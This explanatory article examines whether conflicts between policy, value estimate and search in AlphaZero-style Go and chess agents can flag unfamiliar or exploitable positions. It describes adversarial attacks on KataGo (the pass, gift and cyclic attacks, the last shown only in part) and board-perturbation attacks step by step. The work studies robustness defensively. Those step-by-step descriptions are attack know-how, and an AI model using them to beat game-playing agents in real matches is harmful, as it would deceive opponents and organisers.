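# Disagreement between policy, value and search as a warning of unfamiliar or exploitable states

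## The three judgements and how they can conflict

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. KataGo is an open-source Go program that uses the same approach. These programs assess a position in three ways. A neural network produces the policy prior, which gives a probability to each available move, and the value estimate, which predicts how the game will end. A tree search then uses both to look ahead and produces the search result, which consists of its own move distribution and outcome estimate.

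The three judgements can conflict, and when they do, at least one of them is wrong about the position. An alarm, or tripwire, is a rule that flags a position when a measure of this conflict, called a disagreement signal, passes a threshold. The simplest signals take almost no extra computation, because the agent already computes their ingredients. A working alarm would be useful against opponents that exploit an agent's mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings by luring it into blunders that a human would avoid. There seems to be no published test of a disagreement alarm on such positions, so the evidence has to come from experiments with other aims.

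### How the agent chooses a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the network in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* as a function (p, v) = f(s). It takes a position s and outputs a vector p, with one probability for each move, and a number v, the expected outcome from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). In a game without draws, v = 0.8 corresponds to a 90% chance of winning.

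The search grows a tree of future positions, one pass at a time. Each pass is a visit; the papers also call it a simulation or a playout. A pass starts at the current position and walks down the tree, and at every position on the way it takes the move a with the highest sum Q(a) + U(a), where

U(a) = c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier passes reached through a. P(a) is the prior for a, N(a) counts the visits to a so far, and N is the total over all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores; KataGo's training run used 1.1 (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). U is therefore a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. At positions where the opponent is to move, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

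Eventually the walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The search adds it, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes the resulting v in the running average of every move along the path. If the game is over in that position, the search uses the true result instead of a network evaluation. When the visits run out (AlphaZero used 800 per move in training), the agent compares how many went to each move at the root of the tree. In a match it plays the most visited one.

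Training closes the loop. For each position in a self-play game, the program stores the search's visit shares π and the eventual result z, and then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls v towards the result and the second pulls p towards the visit shares. So p is a forecast of what the search will prefer, or, in the words of *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a "distilled approximation" of search. And v is a forecast of who wins when two copies of the same agent play the game out, which is not quite the same as who is winning. Neither term ties p to v. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that the network can therefore put most of its probability on a winning move while v predicts a loss, a condition they call policy-value misalignment.

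Search makes the system play much better. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, at 5,185 Elo points with search and 3,055 without it. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win three games in four. When search overrules the prior, it is therefore sensible to presume that search is right. On this view, most conflicts are a normal part of how the system works, and an alarm has to pick out the few that indicate a problem.

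### What an alarm could measure

The most direct signal compares the prior with the visit shares. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / p(a)),

which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as search puts weight on moves that the prior had nearly ruled out. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The direction matters. KL(p ‖ π), the other way round, grows when search abandons a move with a high prior, and it is infinite as soon as one legal move has no visits at all, which on a Go board is nearly always the case. An alarm should probably use the first form, or smooth the visit counts.

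Developers already measure the disagreement between search and prior, but they use it for training. KataGo shows its network a position more often when the two disagree about it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that draws 70% of its training positions in a similar way. It draws the rest uniformly, partly because surprise "can also reflect search noise or old targets". A live alarm would not be affected by old targets, but it would be affected by search noise. In self-play, KataGo makes a quarter of the prior at the top of the tree random so that the search tries unusual moves. It also forces a minimum number of visits to each move that has received any, then subtracts most of the extra visits before training. An alarm that used the raw visit counts would therefore measure this added noise along with any real disagreement.

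The divergence also depends on the search settings. Wu remarks that a search with few visits usually stays close to the prior. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) states more exactly that this kind of tree search approximately maximises expected value under a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty grows with c, so a very large c reproduces the prior and a c near zero selects the move with the highest value. A threshold tuned at 200 visits and one value of c would have to be retuned if either changed.

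A second signal is the gap between v and the averaged value that search returns for the same position. The two are easy to compare because both are chances of winning. But the average usually includes v as its first entry, so the gap starts at zero and grows only as contrary evidence accumulates. If a thousand visits have averaged 90%, and the search then finds a refutation worth 5% and spends its next hundred visits there, the average falls only to 82%.

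The third comparison doesn't need a search tree. The network evaluates the position after each legal move, and we check whether the moves with the best values also have high priors. Grupen and colleagues turn the values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives each move a share proportional to e raised to its value, and measure the KL divergence between the agent's policy and those shares. The size of this divergence must be interpreted carefully, because values run only from −1 to +1 and the softmax is therefore rather flat. If one move wins and nine lose, and the network values them all perfectly, the softmax gives the winning move only 45%. A policy that plays the winning move with certainty then has a divergence of about 0.8 nats, even though the policy and the values agree on what to play.

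Fourth, an alarm could compare a shallow search with a deeper one by recording the preferred move and the value after 100 visits, then checking whether either has changed after 10,000. The deeper search produces the shallow result along the way, so the only extra computation is any search beyond normal play. This signal shows whether the search has settled, and the results at 100 and 10,000 visits can conflict even where the prior and the shallow search agreed.

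The last signal is a swing in the value from one move to the next. If an agent puts its chance of winning at 95% on one turn and 40% on the next, either the opponent found a good move or the earlier estimate was wrong. Wang and colleagues saw KataGo's predicted chances oscillate wildly in some of the games it lost to their attackers. This signal appears only when the estimate has already dropped, which limits its use as an alarm. An alarm needs some lead time, meaning moves left between the alarm and the last chance to save the game.

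### Two invented positions

Two hypothetical positions illustrate the first two signals. In each, the agent has three moves with prior probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and its value estimate is a 90% chance of winning.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Visit shares after search | 0.10, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Value estimate | 90% | 90% |
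| Value after search | 35% | 92% |
| KL of search from prior | about 2.1 nats | below 0.01 nats |
| Value gap | 55 points | 2 points |

In position A, almost all of the divergence comes from the third move, whose probability rose from 5% to 85%. That move contributes 0.85 × ln 17, or about 2.4 nats, and the other two subtract a little. Search rejected the agent's favourite move and erased its comfortable lead, so any reasonable alarm would flag this position.

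The policy divergence and the value gap need not rise together. If position A had a searched value of 89% and the same visit shares, the divergence would still be 2.1 nats, but only because search favoured a different way to reach the same win. If position B had a searched value of 35%, the divergence would stay below 0.01 but the value gap would be 55 points, because the network chose the right move but greatly overestimated its chances in a game that was going badly. An alarm based on divergence alone would flag the harmless disagreement in position A and miss the serious error in position B.

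Position B, with the figures in the table, is the hard case. The search confirmed both the network's prior and its value estimate, and slightly raised the win chance. A won position can produce these figures, but so can a lost one if the prior, the value estimate and the search all have the same error, so no threshold on the figures can distinguish the two cases.

### When search can contradict the network

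The three judgements are far from independent, which makes a shared blind spot more likely. If they were independent, agreement among all three would be strong evidence that they were right, and a position like B would seldom be lost. But the network supplies both the priors that steer the search and the values that the search averages. Search gets outside information only when a pass reaches a finished game and the rules score it. Otherwise, its result can differ from the network's judgement of the current position only if it reaches later positions that the same network judges differently.

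If the network gives the same value to every position in the tree, Q is equal for all moves and drops out of the selection formula's comparison. The search then always takes the move with the highest P(a) / (1 + N(a)). This evens out the ratio across the moves, so the visits end up roughly in proportion to the prior p, as Wu notes. The average value from the search also matches v, so both signals are near zero whether the constant value is right or wrong.

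The prior also affects how soon the search first visits a move. If all moves have equal values and the favourite has a prior of 0.80, the search first visits a move with a prior of 0.05 after about 15 visits to the favourite. For a move with a prior of 0.001, it takes about 800, which is as many simulations as AlphaZero ran per move in training. KataGo normally delays the first visit further, because it initially values an unvisited move somewhat below the position it comes from. A search of ordinary size may therefore never visit a very low-prior move that refutes the agent's plan.

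This dependence is most harmful when the move that matters is the opponent's, as it often is, because an agent of this kind models its opponent with its own network. Wang and colleagues observe that this makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the agent. Against any other opponent, the search mainly explores replies the agent would choose itself. Their attackers avoided this problem by using the victim's network to predict the victim's moves during search.

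Search can average out scattered errors in the value network, but not an error shared by most of the positions it examines. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that averaging over a large subtree lets the network's errors cancel out, whereas the alpha-beta search used by earlier chess programs carries the largest error up to the top of the tree. But if the network wrongly scores a group of stones as safe, and the group stays on the board in nearly every line searched, the error has the same sign at nearly every leaf and remains in the average.

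Search should be a good check on errors that a few moves of play expose, such as a capture that the network misjudges now but evaluates correctly once it is one move away, but a poor check on errors that persist beyond the depth it reaches. The length of the game also matters, because a search in tic-tac-toe soon reaches finished games with real results, while a search in the middle of a Go game hardly ever does. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had some protection against these deeper errors because they also played positions out to the end with a fast, crude policy and used the results in their evaluations. AlphaGo Zero dropped these rollouts and relied on the network alone to evaluate positions at the edge of the tree. It was much stronger than the earlier versions, but it no longer had a second estimate to compare with the network's.

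### Unfamiliar states and exploitable states

A disagreement alarm might be used to detect out-of-distribution states, which are unlike those that training covered well, or exploit-prone states, in which an opponent can make the agent blunder. These uses overlap, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for the other.

Whether a state is unfamiliar depends on how it compares with the training data, not on an opponent. A Go board with a dozen pointless stones in the corners may resemble nothing in millions of self-play games and still be trivial to win. Grupen and colleagues found something similar in tic-tac-toe, where AlphaZero's value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training, although the agent as a whole played optimally.

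Exploitability depends on what an opponent could do. In game theory it is a property of a whole strategy. Wang and colleagues define it as the expected payoff that the best possible counter-strategy achieves beyond what perfect play on both sides would give. An exploit-prone state is one where an opponent can gain some of that extra payoff, and it can be completely familiar to the agent. Suppose a position has come up in thousands of self-play games, and the agent's copies always continued in one of three ways, all of which the network handles well. The value estimate will be accurate for those games, but an opponent who knows a fourth continuation can still win. The positions become unfamiliar only after the opponent plays it. Before that, the fourth continuation has a tiny prior and few or no visits, so signals that rely on search contain little information about it.

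The three judgements can also conflict in states that are neither unfamiliar nor exploitable. In Go, a ladder is a capturing sequence that may run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero came to understand them only late in its training. Search can read a ladder move by move, so it will overturn the evaluation of a network that misjudges one, even in an ordinary position against an opponent who is not trying to exploit the network.

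Detecting unfamiliar states and detecting exploitable ones therefore need different tests. The first test needs a record of how often training visited each state, or states like it. The second needs an opponent that can exploit such states, and the tester should report precision, the share of flagged states from which that opponent wins. An alarm could do well on the first test and have a precision close to zero on the second.

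## The pass and gift attacks on KataGo

One way to find exploitable states is to train an opponent solely to beat a particular agent. Wang and colleagues did this to KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019 and which was the strongest publicly available Go program when they attacked it. The first successful attack they found was the pass attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, used the same method on a later KataGo network and found the gift attack. Both attacks exploit errors that a few moves of play expose, so an alarm based on disagreement between policy, value and search should be more likely to catch them than errors that take more moves to expose.

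### An opponent trained against one victim

Wang and colleagues train an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. Unlike in self-play, where both sides' moves are used for training, the adversary trains only on its own moves. It can run the victim's network on any position but has no access to the network's weights. The adversary starts with random weights and would lose every game to a strong opponent, so the first victim is an older, weaker KataGo network. Whenever the adversary wins more than half its games, they replace the victim with a stronger network.

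Training the pass adversary took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, although KataGo would easily beat those same amateurs, which is evidence that it exploits a specific weakness in KataGo instead of playing better Go. It is also narrowly specialised. By the end of training, it won almost every game against its final target but only about 22% against the older network it had first trained against.

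### Passing while ahead

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, normally 19 by 19. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores one point for each of its stones on the board and one for each empty point in areas that touch only its own stones. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

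Before counting, human players usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove them. Computer rules score the board automatically. Under the rules used in these games, a stray stone inside enemy territory stays on the board and counts unless the groups around it are provably impossible to capture.

The pass attack exploits that condition. The adversary takes one corner and lets the victim dominate the rest of the board, but leaves some stones inside the victim's areas. A human would consider those stones dead and the game won by the victim. The victim could capture the stones but passes instead, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary's corner counts in full, but the victim's large empty areas count for neither player because they also touch the adversary's stones.

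KataGo misjudged the game it was configured to play and was not merely following human custom. It has optional settings that encourage human-style passing, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off. The network also receives the scoring rules as input, and its training included games under these rules. Wu estimates that these exact rules made up a few percent of the data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting games that differed only in details such as self-capture.

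Wang and colleagues examined 250 games in which KataGo played without search, choosing its moves directly from the policy prior. At that setting it is about as strong as a weak professional. It passed and lost in 247 games, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its final move, its value estimate gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning in every game. It predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but one move later it lost by an average of 86.26 points.

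The policy prior and the value estimate therefore supported each other, since the prior led to a pass and the value estimate made passing look safe. The value estimate after the pass was over 99.5%, so no other move could have looked more than half a percentage point better. A swing in value between turns could not have given a warning either, because the game ended before the victim's next turn.

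The softmax comparison that Grupen and colleagues use might have given a large but uninformative number. When 200 legal moves all appear to win, a policy that is certain to pass has a divergence of about 5.3 nats, whether or not the win is real.

A neural network can evaluate such positions accurately. The adversary's own network put its chance of winning at 98.6% on average, and the true figure was 98.8%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the victim failed because these games look so different from its self-play games. If they are right, the states were both unfamiliar and exploitable, yet the victim's policy and value outputs did not conflict.

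### What a few visits change

Search can correct this error because the game ends after the victim's pass and the adversary's reply, so the true result is only two moves away. How the search divides its visits determines whether it corrects the error in time.

Suppose that the network gives a 99.5% chance of winning to every position it evaluates. The search tries the pass first, and every later visit through the pass continues to the opponent's pass, which scores as a loss. Let the exploration constant be 1.1, and let an untried move start 0.1 below the position's average on the scale from −1 to +1. The selection formula then gives these results after eight visits, for two different priors:

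| | Prior: pass 0.80, best alternative 0.10 | Prior: pass 0.90, best alternative 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the pass | 3 | 8 |
| Visits to the alternative | 5 | 0 |
| KL of search from prior | 0.9 nats | 0.1 nats |
| Value after search | 77% | 22% |
| Move played | Alternative | Pass |

With the stronger prior, the search finds the loss on its second visit but never tries another move. Every losing visit lowers the position's average value, which also lowers the estimate for untried moves, so the prior keeps sending the search back to the pass. The policy divergence is then close to zero when the agent is about to blunder, while the value gap is very large. With the weaker prior, the divergence is high, but the agent has already chosen a safe move. An alarm for an agent that searches this little should therefore use the value gap.

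The measured win rates are consistent with this explanation. An adversary using 200 visits won all 160 games against a victim without search but only 15.3% against a victim with eight visits, and giving the adversary more visits did not help. This adversary assumed that the victim would play directly from its prior. When Wang and colleagues had it simulate the victim's search as well, its win rate at eight victim visits rose to 87.8%, presumably because it could steer towards positions where such a short search still chose to pass. Its win rate fell to 8% at 16 victim visits, and the attack stopped working at 32 or more.

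These win rates are only indirect evidence about whether disagreement would work as an alarm. They show that search changed the outcome of many games, but not how far the search result differed from the prior or the value estimate, or on which move. Eight visits also make KataGo about 325 Elo points stronger overall, so some of the extra wins may have been won through better play long before any pass. The win rates also don't measure false alarms. In ordinary games, the network might favour a pass while a few dead stones are still on the board, and search would then contradict it even though nobody was trying to exploit anything.

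### The gift attack

The gift attack is a harder test because it works against an agent that searches at a superhuman level. The victim, KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, lost 91% of its games to the gift adversary at 512 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary took about 6% as much compute as training the victim.

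In Go, a group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. A rule called positional superko prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board.

The gift itself takes place next to an adversary group that should die:

1. The victim plays a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two stones.
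2. The adversary captures them.
3. The victim would now like to capture one stone back, but this would restore the board as it was before the gift, so superko forbids it.
4. The adversary uses the extra turn to complete a second eye, and its group is alive.

Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would gain the victim nothing even without superko. The network's input also marks the moves that superko currently forbids, so the network has the information it needs once the ban takes effect.

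Their project page, *Positional adversarial training*, follows one such game move by move. By move 24, the victim estimates its chance of winning at 98%. It first offers two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and keeps making similar offers. Move 263 gives the adversary's group one eye, and from then on a gift at that spot would save the whole group. The victim makes this mistake at move 344, and by move 347 the group is safe. The victim still appears to be ahead, but it repeats the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and loses.

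The harmless offers are of limited use for an alarm. A deeper search at move 206 would have found no loss. Comparing the prior with the search at move 344 might also have shown little, because the 512-visit search chose the gift. The reversal at move 347 is more promising. If the victim's predicted score dropped when the first group came alive, an alarm on that drop would have sounded 19 moves before the decisive gift.

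Wu examined the network's raw outputs on these positions and describes the error as a blind spot two or three moves deep in both policy and value. When he changed the superko setting in the input, the predictions did not change, although the setting decides who wins. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises, because the exact form of superko almost never matters and similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless.

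On this account, the gift positions are exploitable but don't look especially strange, so a detector that compared board shapes with training data might well miss them. Wu's check would reveal the problem without any search, because it tests whether an input that should change the evaluation actually does. But someone has to know in advance which input matters.

More search defeats the attack, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply once the victim has more than 1,024 visits. Tseng and colleagues think this happens because the adversary must meet two conflicting conditions. The gift must look at least as good as every other move on the board, or the victim will play elsewhere. But the victim must also spend too few visits on the gift to read the next few moves. The more visits the victim has, the more exactly the adversary must balance the rest of the board.

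Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, ran into this limit when he tried the attack by hand. He beat the victim when it had one visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits he could still build the right shapes, but the victim did not offer the gift. This is probably the closest thing to a direct observation of search overruling the network on gift positions, though it comes from a few separate games rather than two searches of the same position.

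Comparing a 512-visit search with one of several thousand visits would therefore probably flag many of these gifts before the victim plays them. This is an inference from win rates, and the remedy would take a lot of compute if the agent had to run the deeper search on every move.

A network can also have weaknesses that its win rate doesn't show. The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 KataGo network, even when that network had only four visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the gift positions. The adversary had apparently learned to lead only one particular victim into those positions.

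### A rule in place of an alarm

Wang and colleagues stopped the pass attack without having to detect it. They changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal move left outside its own pass-alive territory. Pass-alive territory is area enclosed by groups that the opponent could never capture, even if their owner passed on every turn. The rule applies after the search and overrides the output of both the network and the search. The adversary then lost all 1,600 evaluation games, which also confirmed that passing early had caused KataGo's earlier defeats.

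An alarm could hardly improve on that result, because it would need some search to produce a conflict, and with 32 visits the search already avoids the losing pass. The alarm would be most useful in cases like the second column of the table, where the search has found the loss but not yet an alternative, and the right response is to keep searching.

The rule does weaken KataGo. The protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected version when neither used search, a loss of about 30 Elo points. Some of this loss probably comes from positions called seki, in which two opposing groups share their last empty points and whoever plays there first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass. In one example, KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the protected version has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5. One adversary that Wang and colleagues trained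 against the protected version learned to set up such positions.

The rule also covers only the failure its designers had already seen. Repeating the adversary's training against the protected KataGo produced the cyclic attack, which doesn't involve passing. The gift attack also needed a separate fix, and KataGo's developer added positions from it to the training data in February 2024. The gift adversary then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. An alarm based on disagreement, if it worked, wouldn't need a new fix for each attack, because a large enough value gap or a reversal under deeper search would trigger it whatever the cause.

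## Go boards altered by irrelevant stones

The pass and gift adversaries had to steer a whole game towards a blunder. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead took positions from existing game records, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and looked for boards where the agent's evaluation or choice of move became badly wrong. They found at least one such board in most of the games they tried. These boards seem well suited to testing a disagreement alarm, except that they cannot show how many errors an alarm based on deeper search would miss, because a deeper search decided which boards counted as errors.

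### What counts as a harmless stone

Nobody can say for certain who is ahead in a typical Go position, so Lan and colleagues estimated the win chance with a large KataGo network, using 800 visits per position. They count a stone as harmless if adding it, without changing whose turn it is, shifts this estimate by at most 10 percentage points. Playing such a stone is worth about as much as passing. In the two-stone version, one stone is black and the other white. Each must be harmless alone, and the estimate for the board with both must also stay within 10 points. The stones must lie in territory that already clearly belongs to one player, where extra stones rarely matter and a person can check them quickly.

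The added stones could also make the referee misjudge the position, especially when the agent under attack is also KataGo. Lan and colleagues therefore take the move the referee chose on the original board, play it on the altered board, and evaluate the result. They use that value if it is better than the one the referee found without this step.

They then look for two kinds of error. In a value attack, the agent's estimate must be within 15 points of the referee's on the original board and at least 50 points away on the altered one. In a policy attack, the agent must choose a sound move on the original board and a move that loses at least 50 points on the altered one. The original move must still be good on the altered board, and the new move must be bad on the original, so that a person can compare the two moves directly.

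An average game yields about 600,000 altered boards, too many for the referee to search one by one. To reduce the work, Lan and colleagues go through each game backwards, because a stone that would gain something late would usually have gained something earlier too, when more of the board was open. Once they have ruled out a stone, they don't check it again for earlier positions.

The second shortcut eliminates more than 99% of the altered boards before the referee has to search them. If the agent's estimate for an altered board is at least 50 points from the referee's, and the alteration moved the referee's own estimate by at most 10, then the agent's estimate must be at least 40 points from the referee's estimate for the original board. The referee's original estimate is already available, so testing this condition takes only one evaluation by the agent. The whole method is usually over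 a hundred times faster than checking every board.

### Two stones that change KataGo's move

The paper's main example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black is to move, and KataGo with 50 visits plays E1, on the bottom edge, killing a group of white stones. Lan and colleagues then add stones at B19, on the top edge, and P1, ten columns to the right of E1. KataGo now plays E11, though even an amateur can see that E1 is better. E11 saves four black stones but gives up much more territory, and Black will probably lose.

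Lan and colleagues explain that KataGo's prior for E1 has become so low that 50 visits aren't enough to show how good the move is. A signal that compares the prior with the 50-visit search could therefore stay small, because the search largely follows the prior in avoiding E1. A comparison with 800 visits is more likely to work, but it could also fail. The referee was given E1 as a hint, whereas an agent in a real game would have to find the move unaided, and a low enough prior can keep even an 800-visit search from trying it.

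### Success rates and search

An attack on a game succeeds if it finds one such board at any point in the game. Lan and colleagues attacked four Go programs, KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, on 99 games between professionals, between AIs, or between a professional and an AI. Against the networks without search, adding two stones led to a losing move in 92% of games for KataGo, 96% for CGI and 97% for the other two. It led to a wrong evaluation in 98% of games for Leela Zero and in all games for the other three. When only errors of at least 70 points counted, the rates fell to 82–93% for moves and 84–100% for evaluations.

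The strongest program had the most robust policy, but the value estimates showed no such pattern. Lopsided games were harder to attack. In 20 games between KataGo and a much weaker opponent that used five visits, adding one stone never produced a losing move.

Lan and colleagues tested the effect of search only on KataGo, using 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games and the 50-point threshold:

| Visits | Wrong evaluation, one stone | Wrong evaluation, two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, two stones |
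|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The abstract says that KataGo with 50 visits plays a losing move in 58% of these games, but the detailed results give 68% for losing moves and 58% for wrong evaluations. The difference is only two of the 19 games.

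A search of only five visits didn't help the agent. One added stone produced a losing move in every game, compared with 84% of games for the network alone. By 50 visits, the one-stone attack usually failed, although two stones still worked in 13 of the 19 games (68%). These boards were also harder to find. The policy attack needed an average of about 90,000 evaluations by the agent per game, up from about 18,000 without search. The 68% is the share of games in which the attack found a board that fooled the agent, and only a tiny fraction of altered boards do.

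### Why the labels cannot count missed errors

An alarm that compared the agent's result with the referee's hint-assisted result would flag every board in the collection, so a perfect detection rate on these boards would not show how well the alarm works. In a value attack, the two results differ by at least 50 points by definition. In a policy attack, the referee rates the agent's move at least 50 points below the best one.

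Suppose that harmless stones mislead the agent on 1,000 boards, and that they also mislead the referee on 400 of those. On those 400, the referee's estimate would typically move by more than 10 points, so the method would classify the stones as relevant and discard the boards. The other 600 would enter the collection, and the alarm would flag them all. Its measured detection rate would be 100%, even though it had missed 40% of the errors. The collection also leaves out errors that the agent and referee shared before any stone was added, because the two agree about those boards.

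False alarms have the same problem. Lan and colleagues removed original positions where the referee's network and its 800-visit search differed by more than 10 points, and those are the positions an alarm might have wrongly flagged. Among the altered boards, a large enough disagreement is an error by definition, so it can't also count as a false alarm.

Lan and colleagues showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after longer discussion. In every policy attack on a network without search, the players could also see that the new move was losing. When the agent used search, they could confirm this for only 70% of the moves, because search avoids the most obvious blunders. For the other 30%, the only evidence of a mistake is the referee's evaluation.

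In NoGo, another board game, the researchers did this check with a program that has no neural network. The program had lost all 1,000 of its games against the network under attack, but it could confirm serious mistakes by that network in half of 20 games. These checks support the precision of the labels, since most of the flagged errors are real. They don't reveal missed errors, because the people and the NoGo program checked only boards that the referee had already accepted.

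Counting missed errors would require an independent evaluation of the altered boards before the referee filters them. Exact solvers can do this for some Go endgames. Husna and Müller (2025) used one in *Analysing KataGo* and found that deeper search sometimes replaced a winning move with a losing one, so deeper search is not guaranteed to be more accurate.

### The objection about move history

Wang and colleagues object that the altered boards are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives recent moves as well as the current position, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just made a poor move. It has wasted a stone in the two-stone version, and in the one-stone version it has either wasted a stone or passed while its opponent wasted one. An attacker who could force such a move would have easier ways to win, such as making KataGo resign.

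Lan and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They discuss the work of Wang and colleagues only to argue that the pass adversary would lose under normal human scoring. They also acknowledge that they have no way to lead an agent into the positions they find.

Their own results partly support the objection. In the E1 example, the network picks the right move without any search if its input shows that the last move before the added stones was White's at E3. KataGo's configuration file has an analysis setting meant to limit the influence of "bad or bogus move sequences" on the network's predictions. To reduce the problem, Lan and colleagues changed the order of recent moves in the network's input and averaged the resulting prior with the usual one. This lowered the success rate of the policy attack on KataGo's network from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. Move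 history therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not all.

The objection matters more when an alarm is meant to detect exploit-prone states. An opponent can't normally force these boards to arise, so they are weak evidence about such states. They are better evidence about out-of-distribution states, because a record in which a strong player wastes a move is rare in self-play. The reordering also suggests a possible warning signal, the difference between the two priors before averaging. It needs only one extra network evaluation and no referee, but Lan and colleagues used the second prior to improve play and did not test it as a warning.

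### Comparing positions that must have the same value

The rules of a game can expose some evaluation errors without an outside judge. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program based on AlphaZero's method, gave equal values to pairs of chess positions that must have equal values. If the two values differ substantially, at least one is wrong, but the check can't identify which.

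They used four checks:

- **Mirroring:** White and Black exchange set-ups, and the turn passes to the other colour.
- **Board transformation:** the board is rotated or reflected. This preserves the value only if there are no pawns and no castling rights.
- **Forced move:** a player with only one legal move makes it.
- **Recommended move:** the program plays its own preferred move. Small changes are normal here, because the end of the game is one move closer.

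Fluri and colleagues ran the transformation check on 200,000 artificial positions and each of the other checks on 400,000 positions from master games. Leela searched each position with 400 visits and gave it a value from −1 to +1. The table shows how often the two values being compared differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
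| Board transformation | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.07% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

The large failures are rare but can be serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

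More search reduces these failures. With a single visit, playing the recommended move changed the value by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions. The rate fell to 0.2% at 400 visits and 0.03% at 3,200. Failures are also more common in positions chosen to produce them. At 1,600 visits, an evolutionary algorithm that modified boards to increase the disagreement found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

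Used as an alarm, the recommended-move check with a threshold of 0.25 would flag about one master-game position in 500. Each flag would indicate a real inconsistency, but not necessarily one that an opponent could exploit. The checks also miss cases where KataGo makes the same error in both positions. If KataGo misapplies the superko rule in a gift position, it presumably does so in every rotation of the board, so a rotation check would not detect the error.

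Some violations are also temporary. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier set of consistency tests on Stockfish, a chess program with a different kind of search. They found that a violation could disappear when Stockfish searched one move deeper and return at a later depth. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, there was always a depth beyond which no violations remained. Most of the differences arose because flipping the board changes the order in which Stockfish considers the legal moves, so a limited search explores different lines. Martin and colleagues regard this as a normal feature of the search, not a fault. An alarm could be limited to violations that persist as the search deepens, but the deeper searches would require much of the extra computation that a simple consistency check avoids.

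## The cyclic attack on KataGo

The pass and gift attacks stop working once KataGo searches deeply enough, but the cyclic attack still wins most games when KataGo uses ten million visits per move. This makes it the hardest case for an alarm that relies on search disagreeing with the network. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack by training an adversary against a version of KataGo that cannot pass too early.

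### How the attack works

Go players call the empty points next to a group its liberties. A group without two eyes can still survive if it connects to a safe group or captures some of the stones around it. In a cyclic attack, the victim has a large group that needs to do one of these things, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead in one quarter of the board.
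2. The victim surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it.

The defence is easy for people. Tseng and colleagues point out that the victim only has to capture the small group inside the ring first, since that group has few liberties and cannot escape.

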